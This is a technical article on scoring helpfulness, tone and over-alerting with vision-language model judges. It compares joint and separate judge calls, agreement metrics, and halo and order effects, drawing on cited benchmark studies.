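# Scoring several rubric dimensions with one vision-language judge: joint calls, separate calls and their reliability

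## What is a joint judge call, and what are the alternatives?

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's writing by following instructions in a prompt. According to the guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, developers have turned to judges partly because human graders are slow and expensive, and partly because automatic measures that count the word sequences a reply shares with a reference text work poorly for open-ended replies.

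A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for vision-language judges, describes the usual inputs as an image, a user's question about it, one or more replies, and the grading criteria. The judge returns a score or a preference, with written reasons. The image lets the judge check a claim such as "the second tin from the left" against the photograph. Some evaluations of visual tasks omit the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, the judge receives a reference answer and a rubric but by default no image, because the rubrics are specific enough to check against the reference answer. When an assistant answers a question about a stranger's photo, there is no reference answer, so the judge needs the image.

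A rubric defines what the judge should grade and what each score means. Without descriptions of the scores, each judge has to interpret them on its own. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* show the common parts of a rubric prompt: a role for the judge, a definition of the quality, a description of every level, optional examples and steps, and then the user's request and the reply. In the fluency template, a 5 requires text free of grammatical errors, a 3 allows errors that may cause the reader some difficulty, and a 1 means parts of the text are incomprehensible.

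### Three dimensions and a kitchen shelf

A user with low vision photographs a kitchen shelf and asks which tin holds tomatoes. The assistant answers correctly and politely, then adds three warnings about a stored knife and a cold kettle.

This is an ordinary request. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind users of Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app that describes photos and answers questions about them. One lab task was to find a soup box among other items, and at home one participant went through ten exchanges with the app to find ranch dressing in her refrigerator. Replies were typically more than ten times as long as what the users had typed or said. The researchers taught users prompts such as "I only care about finding the soup box". For someone listening to the reply, three needless warnings take time and can make the answer harder to pick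 out.

This example uses three dimensions. Helpfulness is how well the reply serves the request. Tone is how courteous and respectful the wording is. Over-alerting is warning, flagging or intervening when the scene does not warrant it. A short rubric could read as follows.

| Score | Helpfulness (high is good) | Tone (high is good) | Over-alerting (high is bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong answer or none | Rude or condescending | No needless warning |
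| 2 | On topic, but the user cannot act on it | Curt | One brief, mild caution too many |
| 3 | Partial answer; the user must ask again | Neutral | One prominent needless warning |
| 4 | Correct, with clutter or a small gap | Polite, with a minor slip | Several needless warnings; the answer is still easy to find |
| 5 | Correct, complete and direct | Polite and respectful throughout | Needless warnings crowd out the answer |

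Plausible scores for the kitchen reply are helpfulness 4, tone 5 and over-alerting 4. A high over-alerting score is bad, so anyone averaging the three scores has to subtract it from 6 first. The mean of 4, 5 and 2 is 3.67. Without the subtraction, the mean would be 4.33, which is too high.

Over-alerting covers only one kind of mistake. A reply that doesn't mention a pan on fire would score a perfect 1 on it, so the rubric has to penalize that omission elsewhere, for instance under helpfulness. Benchmarks for assistive and safety systems check for both mistakes. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests whether models watching a video warn of danger in time, and it includes clips without any risk to count false alarms. Among its 13 models, those that caught more real dangers also raised more false alarms (a correlation of 0.64). *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of replies to blind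 and low-vision users about video clips. Its list of 12 failures includes both redundant output and safety violations, such as telling the user that an unsafe path is safe.

### Four arrangements

The same photo, question and reply can go to a judge in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What goes out | What comes back for the kitchen reply |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | One request: photo, question, reply, one overall rubric | 4 |
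| Joint call | One request: photo, question, reply, all three rubrics | Helpfulness 4, tone 5, over-alerting 4 |
| Separate calls | Three requests, each with photo, question, reply and one rubric | 4 from the first, 5 from the second, 4 from the third |
| Two-stage design | First the photo, with a request to list objects and hazards; then that list, the question, the reply and the rubrics | First "tomatoes second from left, knife in block, kettle off its base"; then the three scores |

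A holistic score is a single number that can reflect several qualities. *VLURes* (2025), a vision-language benchmark for low-resource languages, instructs its judge to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and linguistic quality, and the judge returns one score from 0 to 100. If it gave the kitchen reply 80, nobody could tell from the score that the warnings were the problem.

In a joint call, the judge scores every dimension and reports each score under its own name, often as JSON, a text format with labelled fields. *ComplexIF* (2026), a text benchmark for following instructions over several turns, uses a joint call in which the judge reads the conversation and answers Yes or No to all of a task's judged items in one reply. In Xiong and colleagues' joint prompt for image tasks, the judge must analyse each listed criterion "independently and exclusively" and give a justification and a verdict on each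 in turn. This instruction can't fully isolate the criteria, because a language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on everything before it. When the judge reaches over-alerting, its remarks on helpfulness and tone are already part of the text it is continuing. This is one way halo can arise, the tendency of a rater's scores to move together more than the work justifies.

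Separate calls prevent the judge's answer on one dimension from directly influencing its answer on another, because no request contains the answer to another. In the standard set-up of Xiong and colleagues, a comparison with K criteria takes K requests. *SIGMA* (2026), a method for training a text model on a written specification of its behaviour, also sends one request per rubric item, with an instruction to ignore every other quality of the response. Separate calls require sending the photo and the reply again for each dimension.

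*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of text judges, defines separate and joint calls formally. Let M be the judge, c the conversation, R the full set of rubric items and r one of those items. A separate call gives the verdict M(c, {r}). A joint call gives M(c, R)[r], the verdict for r in the judge's output for the whole set. For an ideal judge, the two verdicts are equal, and adding, removing or reordering the other items changes nothing. Comparing joint and separate calls on the same replies tests how close a real judge comes to this equality.

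Two-stage designs address a different weakness, which is that a judge may score a response without making much use of the image. Zhao and colleagues built a system that runs object detection, depth estimation and tracking on the video, then gives the results to the judge before it checks the response for errors of perception, reasoning and action. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) has the judge first rewrite the candidate answers to agree with the image, then compare the originals with the corrected text. Both stages can also take place in a single judge output. In *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), the judge writes down observations, extracts the claims in each response, checks the claims against the observations, and then evaluates and scores. The judge describes the image early because its attention to the image fades as its output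 grows longer. With an untrained model, this order raised accuracy over open-ended reasoning from 62.4% to 66.2% on comparisons of edited images, and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 samples, so the second gain could easily be chance.

After a first stage that records the image, the scoring stage can be either a joint call or a set of separate calls.

### Why a joint call is not a holistic score

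Joint and holistic calls both take one request, and the literature does not always distinguish between the two terms. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests text judges on one criterion at a time and on whole rubrics. It calls the whole-rubric mode "holistic", but the judge returns one verdict per criterion, so those results apply to joint calls rather than holistic ones.

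Other studies compare a single overall judgment with one broken into parts. *VisExMEM* (2026), on image captions, compares a single alignment score with a procedure in which the same model splits the caption into claims, scores each claim and then gives an overall score. The second procedure happens within one reply, so the comparison doesn't address whether to send the parts as separate requests. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), on text, likewise compares one overall judgment with several criteria that a formula combines. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that such criteria are attractive because a single number doesn't show why a reply got its score or where it went wrong. That is a good reason to want three scores for the kitchen reply, but it doesn't help decide whether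 to collect them in one call or three.

Comparing joint and separate calls requires studies that hold the dimensions fixed and vary only how they are grouped. Xiong and colleagues did this with images. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) did it with text in seven languages, using five criteria. It tested joint and separate calls, each with and without a written rationale before the verdict. The rationale conditions matter because if the judge explained itself in only one arrangement, a difference in scores could come from either the grouping or the rationale.

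In single-reply scoring, the judge grades one reply on a scale, as in the kitchen example. In pairwise scoring, it reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one, overall or on each dimension. Both of these studies use pairwise scoring, so they provide only indirect evidence about scoring with a 1-to-5 rubric.

### Measuring agreement with people

Studies of judges mostly report how closely the judges' scores match human raters' scores. They commonly use four measures of this agreement, which can rank the same judges differently.

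Exact accuracy is the share of replies on which judge and human give the same score. If people score five replies 4, 2, 1, 5, 3 and the judge gives 4, 3, 1, 4, 3, three of the five match and exact accuracy is 60%. The measure is easy to understand, but a guess made without reading the reply can do well on it. On HelpSteer2, a set of text replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a constant guess reached 60.0%, while their three language-model judges, scoring one criterion at a time, reached between 39.2% and 54.6%.

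Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the judge and the human each gave every verdict as often as they do now, but assigned them to replies at random. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets a kappa of 0. Suppose people find over-alerting in 10 of 100 replies and the judge also flags 10, but only 4 replies are flagged by both. They agree on those 4 and on 84 clean replies, so p is 0.88. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. When a fault is this rare, a judge can miss most cases and still reach 88% agreement.

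Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale it ignores how far apart two scores are. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the mean squared difference between paired scores and E is the mean squared difference over all possible pairings of a human score with a judge score. If the human scores for four replies are 1, 2, 4, 5, and one judge gives 2, 2, 4, 4 while another gives 5, 2, 4, 1, both judges have an exact accuracy of 50% and a plain kappa of 0.33. The first judge's weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/3.5 = 0.86. The second judge swapped the scores of the best and worst replies, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 8/5 = −0.60.

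Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones, and a constant offset does not affect it. Human scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and judge scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 have a perfect correlation of 1.0 but an exact accuracy of zero. Some judges do score consistently higher than others. On identical text replies in *ComplexIF*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of tasks on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2%.

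In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language judges score single replies from 1 to 5 on tasks with images. Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, matched the human score most often, on 34.2% of replies, but had the lowest correlation with human scores, 0.303. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation, 0.459, although it matched the human score least often, on 32.1% of replies. Each human label came from a single annotator, which limits how well any judge could do. But a judge that matches the human score on only about a third of replies is a weak basis for a rule such as "reject any reply with over-alerting above 3". Correlation matters more for ranking several assistants, where many scores are averaged.

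## Why do scores for different dimensions move together?

Suppose a judge scores a few hundred replies like the kitchen one, and its helpfulness and tone scores correlate at 0.8. The polite replies may really have been the helpful ones, or the judge may be unable to distinguish the two qualities, in which case the second score adds little to the first. Such a correlation has four possible causes, and separate calls completely remove only one of them.

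| Cause | What it could look like in the kitchen example | Do separate calls remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The qualities really go together | An assistant that misreads the photo names the wrong tin and also warns about a hazard that isn't there | No, and they shouldn't |
| The rubric texts overlap | The same three warnings count as clutter under helpfulness and as needless warnings under over-alerting | No, but rewording the rubric can |
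| The judge forms a general impression, the classic source of halo | A warm, fluent reply gets good scores on everything | No, because each call reads the same reply |
| A score already written sways the next one (order effect) | "Helpfulness: 4" is already on the page when the judge scores tone | Yes |

Several causes can operate at once, and a correlation between two sets of scores isn't enough to identify them. Halo can also produce a negative correlation when a high score is good on one dimension and bad on the other. For example, a judge that favours a reply on everything gives it a high score for helpfulness and a low score for over-alerting.

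### Real associations and overlapping rubrics

Human experts' scores correlate strongly even on criteria designed to be distinct. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former management consultants grade 210 reports by three AI research agents, with one consultant scoring each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria. An expert with more than 15 years in the field had cut a longer draft down to these five to avoid overlap. Correlations between pairs of criteria still averaged about 0.60. They ranged from 0.45, between data integrity (are the facts right?) and format, to 0.74, between data integrity and execution precision (are the calculations right?). The researchers conclude that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five.

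Those scores came from human consultants, so a correlation of 0.6 between a model judge's dimensions doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The consultants' scores aren't a halo-free benchmark, though, because each consultant scored all five criteria for a report and could have let an impression from one criterion affect the next.

Outright failures account for part of the correlation. One agent, o3-deep-research, received 35 zeros across 7 of its 70 reports, so each of those 7 must have scored zero on all five criteria. A few such reports raise every correlation in the table. Recomputing the correlations without the outright failures would show how the dimensions relate among replies that at least attempted the task.

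Overlap between rubric texts is easier to find because it is visible before the judge scores anything. Strands Agents' *Helpfulness Evaluator*, a ready-made judge for AI agents, grades helpfulness on seven levels, from "Not helpful at all" to "Above and beyond". Its documentation lists relevance, completeness, clarity, actionability, and "Tone and professionalism" as factors for the judge to consider. If a team ran this evaluator next to a separate tone score, a rude reply would lose points on both because the instructions for both include tone.

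Helpfulness and over-alerting also overlap in the kitchen rubric. Helpfulness 4 is "Correct, with clutter or a small gap", and the clutter in the kitchen reply is its three warnings, which over-alerting also penalizes. Separate calls wouldn't remove the overlap, since the helpfulness request would still contain the word "clutter". A team could remove it by deleting "clutter" from level 4 and "direct" from level 5. The reply would then score 5 for helpfulness, and only the over-alerting score would reflect the warnings. A team might prefer to keep the overlap, because warnings that bury an answer make it less useful to a listener. But a composite score would then count the warnings twice, and the team should account for that when choosing its weights.

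### How an earlier score reaches a later one

Let x be everything the judge receives, and let s1, s2 and s3 be its scores for helpfulness, tone and over-alerting, in that order. In a joint call, the probability of a particular set of scores is

p(s1, s2, s3 | x) = p(s1 | x) · p(s2 | x, s1) · p(s3 | x, s1, s2)

The vertical bar means "given". The judge produces the tone score given the input and the helpfulness score it has just written, and the over-alerting score given the input and both earlier scores. With separate calls, the probability is

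p(s1 | x) · p(s2 | x) · p(s3 | x)

No score appears to the right of a bar, so no score can influence another.

These formulas leave out two things. If the judge explains its scores, every later score in a joint call also depends on the earlier explanations, which contain far more detail than a digit. The two arrangements also differ slightly in x, because a joint call contains all three rubrics and each separate call contains only one. So even the first score in a joint call, helpfulness, can differ from its counterpart in a separate call, because the joint prompt also includes the rubrics for tone and over-alerting.

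In the kitchen example, suppose the judge writes under helpfulness that the answer is correct but hard to find among three warnings. With that complaint in its context, it might then give tone a 4 for nagging, where a separate call would give a 5. If it instead praises the "useful safety information", a high over-alerting score would contradict its own text, so a 2 or 3 becomes more likely. Earlier scores can also influence later ones. After a 4 and a 5, a pull towards similar digits would raise the over-alerting score, while a pull towards a similarly favourable opinion would lower it, because a high score on that scale is bad. This makes the direction of an order effect hard to predict when the rubric includes a reversed scale.

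An order effect can be invisible in each dimension taken alone. Suppose the kitchen reply is a borderline case, and over many runs the judge gives helpfulness a 4 half the time and a 5 half the time, and does the same for tone. With separate calls, the two scores vary independently. If tone repeats the helpfulness score in 80% of joint calls, it is still split evenly between 4 and 5, so its average and spread don't change. But the correlation between the two scores over repeated runs rises from 0 to 0.6, and the variance of their sum rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes a composite score noisier.

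That example concerns one reply judged many times. Across many different replies, the covariance of two scores (the quantity that a correlation rescales) splits into two parts:

Cov(s1, s2) = E[Cov(s1, s2 | x)] + Cov(E[s1 | x], E[s2 | x])

The covariance between helpfulness and tone scores has two parts. The first is the average covariance between the scores when the judge scores the same reply repeatedly. Separate calls make it zero. The second measures whether replies with a high average helpfulness score also have a high average tone score. Real associations, overlapping rubrics and a general impression all contribute to this second part, and separate calls don't remove them. If a polished opening sentence raises the judge's scores, it does so in every call, because every call includes that sentence.

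Order effects can also act on the second part, since an earlier score can shift the average of a later one. If a judge always gives the same output for the same input, its scores don't vary between runs, so the first part is zero even in a joint call, and any order effect falls entirely in the second. Repeating the request won't reveal that effect, but changing the order of the dimensions or comparing the scores with those from separate calls can.

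### Evidence for order effects

All the order-effect studies here used text without images. The earliest, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), had GPT-4 score summaries of news articles from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single reply. Coherence is how well the sentences work together, and consistency is whether the summary agrees with the article. A summary can easily have one without the other, but the correlation between the two scores was 0.979 for GPT-4, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

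This gap is very large, and a real association between the dimensions can't fully explain it, because people scored the same kind of summaries. But the gap doesn't show that the earlier score caused the later one. GPT-4 could have based both scores on a single overall judgment of each summary, which would produce the same figure.

A second experiment tested the effect of order more directly. The researchers put coherence in each of the four positions among the dimensions and measured how well its scores agreed with the experts' scores. This time the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the measure was Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Agreement was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. Since the summaries and the definition of coherence stayed the same, a general impression can't easily explain the drop. But the drop is small and uneven, and it comes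 from one dimension and one old model. Stureborg and colleagues recommend asking for one attribute per reply, which is sensible advice on this evidence, though the order experiment alone supports it only modestly.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) later tested a related effect on a much larger scale. They examined whether a judge's score changes when the prompt mentions an earlier score for the same work, using 20 fixed texts, eight judges and about 192,000 calls. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. In another, it also labelled the answer as a revision and included the attempt number and a "prior score" on the 0-to-5 scale. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

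Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included this block. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the share of answers reaching the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. The drop averaged about a third of a point on factual questions and was close to zero on code review.

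This result applies to joint calls only by analogy, because the earlier score was for the same overall quality, came from a supposed previous evaluation, and appeared in the prompt rather than in the judge's own reply. In a closer look at some of the judges, adding the block shifted the scores markedly, while changing the prior score below 4 made comparatively little further difference. This suggests that the main influence may have been the information that the work had already failed once, rather than the particular number. The equivalent in a joint call would be a poor helpfulness score making the judge stricter about everything that follows.

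Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried warning the judge to disregard the block and asking it to reason step by step. Neither reduced the shift on the one combination of judge and task they tested, though the warning did improve accuracy in a separate experiment with labelled company data. Similarly, a line in a joint prompt telling the judge to treat each dimension independently may not have much effect, so a team that relies on one should check that it works for its own judge.

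### Evidence for a general impression

The idea of a halo effect comes from research on human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch trace it to Thorndike (1920) and Cooper (1981). They cite it, along with newer findings on model judges, as their reason for making scoring one criterion at a time the main setting in their experiments. The usual explanation in people is that a rater forms an overall opinion of someone and lets it influence the individual ratings. The equivalent for a model judge is that features of a reply relevant to one dimension also affect the reply's scores on others.

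The best test of this scores each dimension in a separate request, which rules out order effects, and changes one quality at a time. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this with text (NLG is natural-language generation). GPT-4 damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, with each edit aimed at a particular quality. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which qualities each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria, one per prompt.

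One kind of edit introduced a false statement without harming the language, for example by reversing a summary's advice on which brand of tablet to choose. It lowered the non-contradiction score by 3.68 points on average, as it should, but it also lowered fluency by 2.80 points and grammaticality by 2.78. Spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality by 3.65 points and non-contradiction by 1.22, even though they don't introduce contradictions.

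Deleting a sentence, by contrast, lowered the informativeness score by only 0.11 points, although that was the score it should have affected. Contradictions and language errors affected unrelated scores, while omissions barely affected even the relevant one, so the judge wasn't responding to quality in general. If a vision-language judge behaves the same way, naming the wrong tin could lower the kitchen reply's tone score, even in a call that asks only about tone.

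GPT-4 detected more of the relevant damage than GPT-3.5, but it was worse at keeping the unrelated scores unchanged. Hu and colleagues tried telling the judge to rely only on the stated criterion, to list specific problems before scoring, and to review its own evaluation. They also tried giving it the definitions of the other criteria. None of these consistently made a large difference. Detailed definitions helped somewhat, since scores for different criteria were most similar when the definitions were shortest. The judges in this study are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

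Another possible remedy is to give each call only the material its dimension requires, for example by leaving the photo out of the tone call. The closest evidence is discouraging. When Stureborg and colleagues removed the source article from GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt, agreement with experts fell on all four dimensions. Even for fluency, which doesn't depend on the article, it fell from 0.237 to 0.212. They recommend keeping the source in every prompt.

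The pairwise comparisons of Xiong and colleagues, made in separate calls, offer indirect evidence about judges that see images. The human annotators often preferred one reply on one criterion and the other reply on another. These conflicts occurred between every pair of criteria and were among the most frequent between completeness and freedom from hallucination, presumably because a fuller description has more room for invented details. A judge that favours the same reply on every criterion will disagree with the annotators on at least one of the two criteria in each conflict.

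On open-ended questions, o4-mini agreed with the annotators on 69.7% of individual criteria. If its mistakes on different criteria were independent, it should have been right on both sides of a conflict about 49% of the time (0.697 squared), but it was right on both only 43.1% of the time. That gap is modest, and conflicts may be harder than average cases. The pattern is clearer for UnifiedReward-7B, a model trained specifically to judge, which was right on 55.2% of individual criteria but on both sides of only 8.4% of conflicts. Independent coin flips would get 25%. Its verdicts on different criteria evidently moved together, even though they came from separate calls.

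This result could come from a general impression, but a judge that tends to pick whichever reply comes first would also give the same verdict on every criterion. Single-reply scoring has no reply order to bias the judge, so a team can't use these figures to estimate how much halo to expect in 1-to-5 scores for the kitchen reply. The figures do show that separate calls with an instruction to consider one criterion "strictly and exclusively" don't guarantee independent verdicts when the judge sees an image.

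### When the dimensions collapse into one

If halo is strong enough, a rubric with several dimensions effectively measures only one. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) call this factor collapse in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They examined popular judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a text benchmark that ranks chat models, and found correlations above 0.93 for most criteria. Two scores with a correlation of 0.93 share about 86% of their variance, so the second adds little information. For comparison, the highest correlation between any two criteria in the consultants' grading was 0.74, although the tasks and criteria were different.

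Feuer and colleagues also measured schematic adherence, which is how well a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the individual criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes the calculation, which fits two regressions that predict the overall verdict from the criterion scores. The first uses a weighted sum of the scores, and the second adds their squares and products. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values, where R² is the share of variation in the verdict that a regression accounts for. It ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

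The low value is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of halo, in which one general impression determines all of the judge's output, including the overall verdict. If that were so, the criterion scores would predict the verdict closely, but for DeepSeek-R1-32B they left 90% of the variation in the verdict unexplained. High correlations between dimensions therefore don't mean that the dimension scores combine to give the overall verdict. A team that wants both an overall score and dimension scores from the same judge should check how the two relate before using one to explain the other.

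### Measuring halo in essay scores

In the most careful measurement so far, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. The judges gave all five scores for an essay in one reply, without written reasons. The study used text only.

A plain correlation between the competencies would say little about halo, since strong writers tend to do well on all of them. Sunkavalli therefore used residual halo, which first subtracts what a statistical model of the ratings can predict. That model treats the chance of a higher score as a matter of the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency:

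log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability of a score in category k. θ is the essay's quality, α is the judge's severity, and δ is the competency's difficulty. ρ allows for differences between repeated scorings, and τ(k) is how hard it is to get from category k − 1 to category k.

1. Use the fitted model to predict the score that each judge should give each essay on each competency.
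2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score and standardize the result, which gives a residual.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of competencies. With five competencies there are ten pairs, and the mean of the ten correlations is the judge's residual halo.

Suppose the model predicts 120 out of 200 for an essay on both grammar and argument, and a judge gives 160 on both, so both residuals are positive. If a judge's residuals rise and fall together like this over hundreds of essays, its residual halo is high. The judges' plain correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but their residual halo was much lower, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 with a mean of 0.264. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, because the model gives each essay a single quality. If two competencies are closely related in real writing, or their rubric texts overlap, their residuals will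 correlate even for a perfect judge.

Sunkavalli had pre-registered a comparison with people, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data. The human scores came from a different source, two sets of English essays for which trained raters had scored individual traits. Residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for the raters of one set and 0.26 for those of the other, or 0.148 when pooled. The judges' mean was 0.116 higher than the pooled figure. The plan required a margin of more than 0.10, so by that criterion the judges narrowly showed more halo than people.

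The comparison had a weakness, because the judges and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages, with different rubrics. The result reversed when Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and calculated residual halo for judges and humans together.

| | Model judges, range | Model judges, median | Two human raters |
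|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered comparison, different essays | 0.15 to 0.49 | mean 0.264 (no median given) | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays and traits, first English set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. But this second comparison was exploratory, and Sunkavalli acknowledges he might not have run it if the first had gone the other way. He considers the question unresolved.

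The human figures changed a great deal between the two calculations, although the human scores were the same, probably because the estimate of essay quality changed. When that estimate uses only human scores, it absorbs much of what the two raters have in common. When scores from 11 model judges are added, they dominate the estimate, and the humans' disagreements with the models end up in the human residuals. Residual halo is therefore only comparable between raters who scored the same work with the same rubric in the same analysis, so a published figure for one judge can't serve as a threshold for another team's judge.

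Comparing joint and separate calls avoids most of these difficulties, because each judge is compared with itself on the same essays. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score 125 of the Brazilian essays, with a separate call for each of the five competencies, or 3,750 calls in all. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 with joint calls to 0.16 with separate calls, and it fell for five of the six judges. This test was also exploratory, because he added it after the registered study. It used text without images, and the judges wrote no reasons, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge explains each score before giving the next.

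If the result holds up, about half of the residual halo in those joint calls came from scoring the competencies together. The other half remained when the judges scored each competency in a separate call, without the other scores, as we would expect if a general impression of each essay also influenced the scores or if the rubric texts overlapped. For the kitchen rubric, it makes sense to remove overlapping wording first, since that requires no extra calls, and then compare joint and separate calls on the same replies.

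Less halo doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. When Mikhailov and colleagues had text judges write rationales, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than joint calls on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each possible verdict equally.

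## Does scoring everything in one call make the judge less accurate?

Scoring everything in one call makes some judges less accurate, but most of the measured differences in average accuracy are small, and several favour the joint call. The clearer risk is with replies that are good on one dimension and bad on another, like the correct and polite kitchen reply with three needless warnings. On such replies, a joint call can push a judge towards the same verdict on every dimension, and this may hardly change the average accuracy over all replies.

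### The direct test with images

Xiong and colleagues published the direct test with images in November 2025. Their benchmark contains 425 requests, each with an image, a question and two replies. People made 1,425 judgments, each about which reply is better on one criterion. Of the requests, 299 are open-ended, such as writing a caption or describing a comic panel to a blind listener. The other 126 are reasoning tasks with a checkable answer, such as maths problems and visual puzzles. The criteria for open-ended replies are completeness, visual grounding (use of details in the image), freedom from hallucination, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning tasks, they are visual grounding, logic, freedom from hallucination, exploration of alternatives, and conciseness.

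Nine doctoral students in computer science made the human judgments. Three students judged each item, one criterion at a time. The benchmark includes a judgment only if all three chose the same reply, or if two did and the third called a tie.

Xiong and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. They dropped a pair of replies when three strong models agreed on which was better overall, and favoured pairs on which the human verdicts conflict across criteria. At least one conflict occurs in 206 of the open-ended requests and 109 of the reasoning requests. Such conflicts are probably less common in an assistant's everyday replies, so these accuracy figures don't predict how well a judge would do on ordinary data.

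The benchmark has three metrics besides the share of correct verdicts. In the formulas, X is the set of requests, C(x) is the set of criteria that people judged for request x, y(x, c) is the human choice on criterion c, and ŷ(x, c) is the judge's choice. X* is the set of requests with at least one conflict, and P(x) is the set of conflicting pairs of criteria in request x. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

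Pluralistic accuracy is the share of requests on which the judge gets every criterion right:

PAcc = (1 / |X|) · Σ over x in X of 1{ŷ(x, c) = y(x, c) for every c in C(x)}

Trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflict requests on which the judge gives different verdicts for at least one conflicting pair of criteria:

TOS = (1 / |X*|) · Σ over x in X* of 1{ŷ(x, a) ≠ ŷ(x, b) for at least one pair (a, b) in P(x)}

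The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs on which the judge gets both criteria right:

CMR = [Σ over x in X*, and over (a, b) in P(x), of 1{ŷ(x, a) = y(x, a) and ŷ(x, b) = y(x, b)}] / [Σ over x in X* of |P(x)|]

To see how they differ, suppose reply A is the kitchen reply with three warnings, and reply B curtly names the right tin and gives no warnings. People prefer B on helpfulness and over-alerting but A on tone. That makes two conflicts, one between helpfulness and tone and one between tone and over-alerting.

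| | Helpfulness | Tone | Over-alerting | Criteria right | Every criterion right? | Trade-off noticed? | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | B | A | B | | | | |
| Judge P | B | B | B | 2 of 3 | No | No | 0 of 2 |
| Judge Q | A | A | B | 2 of 3 | No | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Both judges get two of the three criteria right, but judge P does so by choosing B every time. Trade-off sensitivity detects this, because a judge fails on a conflict request only if it chooses the same reply on every criterion. The metric doesn't require the verdicts to be correct, so a judge that answered A, B, A would pass despite being wrong on all three criteria.

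### What the joint call changed

In the joint-call experiment, Xiong and colleagues put all the criteria for a request into one prompt and kept the same sampling settings. Both the joint and the single-criterion prompts asked for a written justification before each verdict, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of grouping the criteria. The table gives percentages for four judges, with separate calls before the arrow and joint calls after it. Mean accuracy is the average over the five criteria.

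| Judge | Mean accuracy | Every criterion right | Conflicts matched | Trade-offs noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-ended tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 → 64.9 | 31.4 → 30.1 | 44.9 → 26.4 | 66.0 → 38.8 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 29.8 → 34.8 | 38.5 → 43.5 | 62.6 → 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 → 68.8 | 32.8 → 36.8 | 43.1 → 40.1 | 64.6 → 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 → 67.1 | 28.8 → 32.1 | 37.9 → 41.1 | 66.5 → 62.6 |
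| *Reasoning tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 63.2 | 41.3 → 34.1 | 55.2 → 34.5 | 84.4 → 58.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 45.2 → 47.6 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 78.9 → 82.6 |
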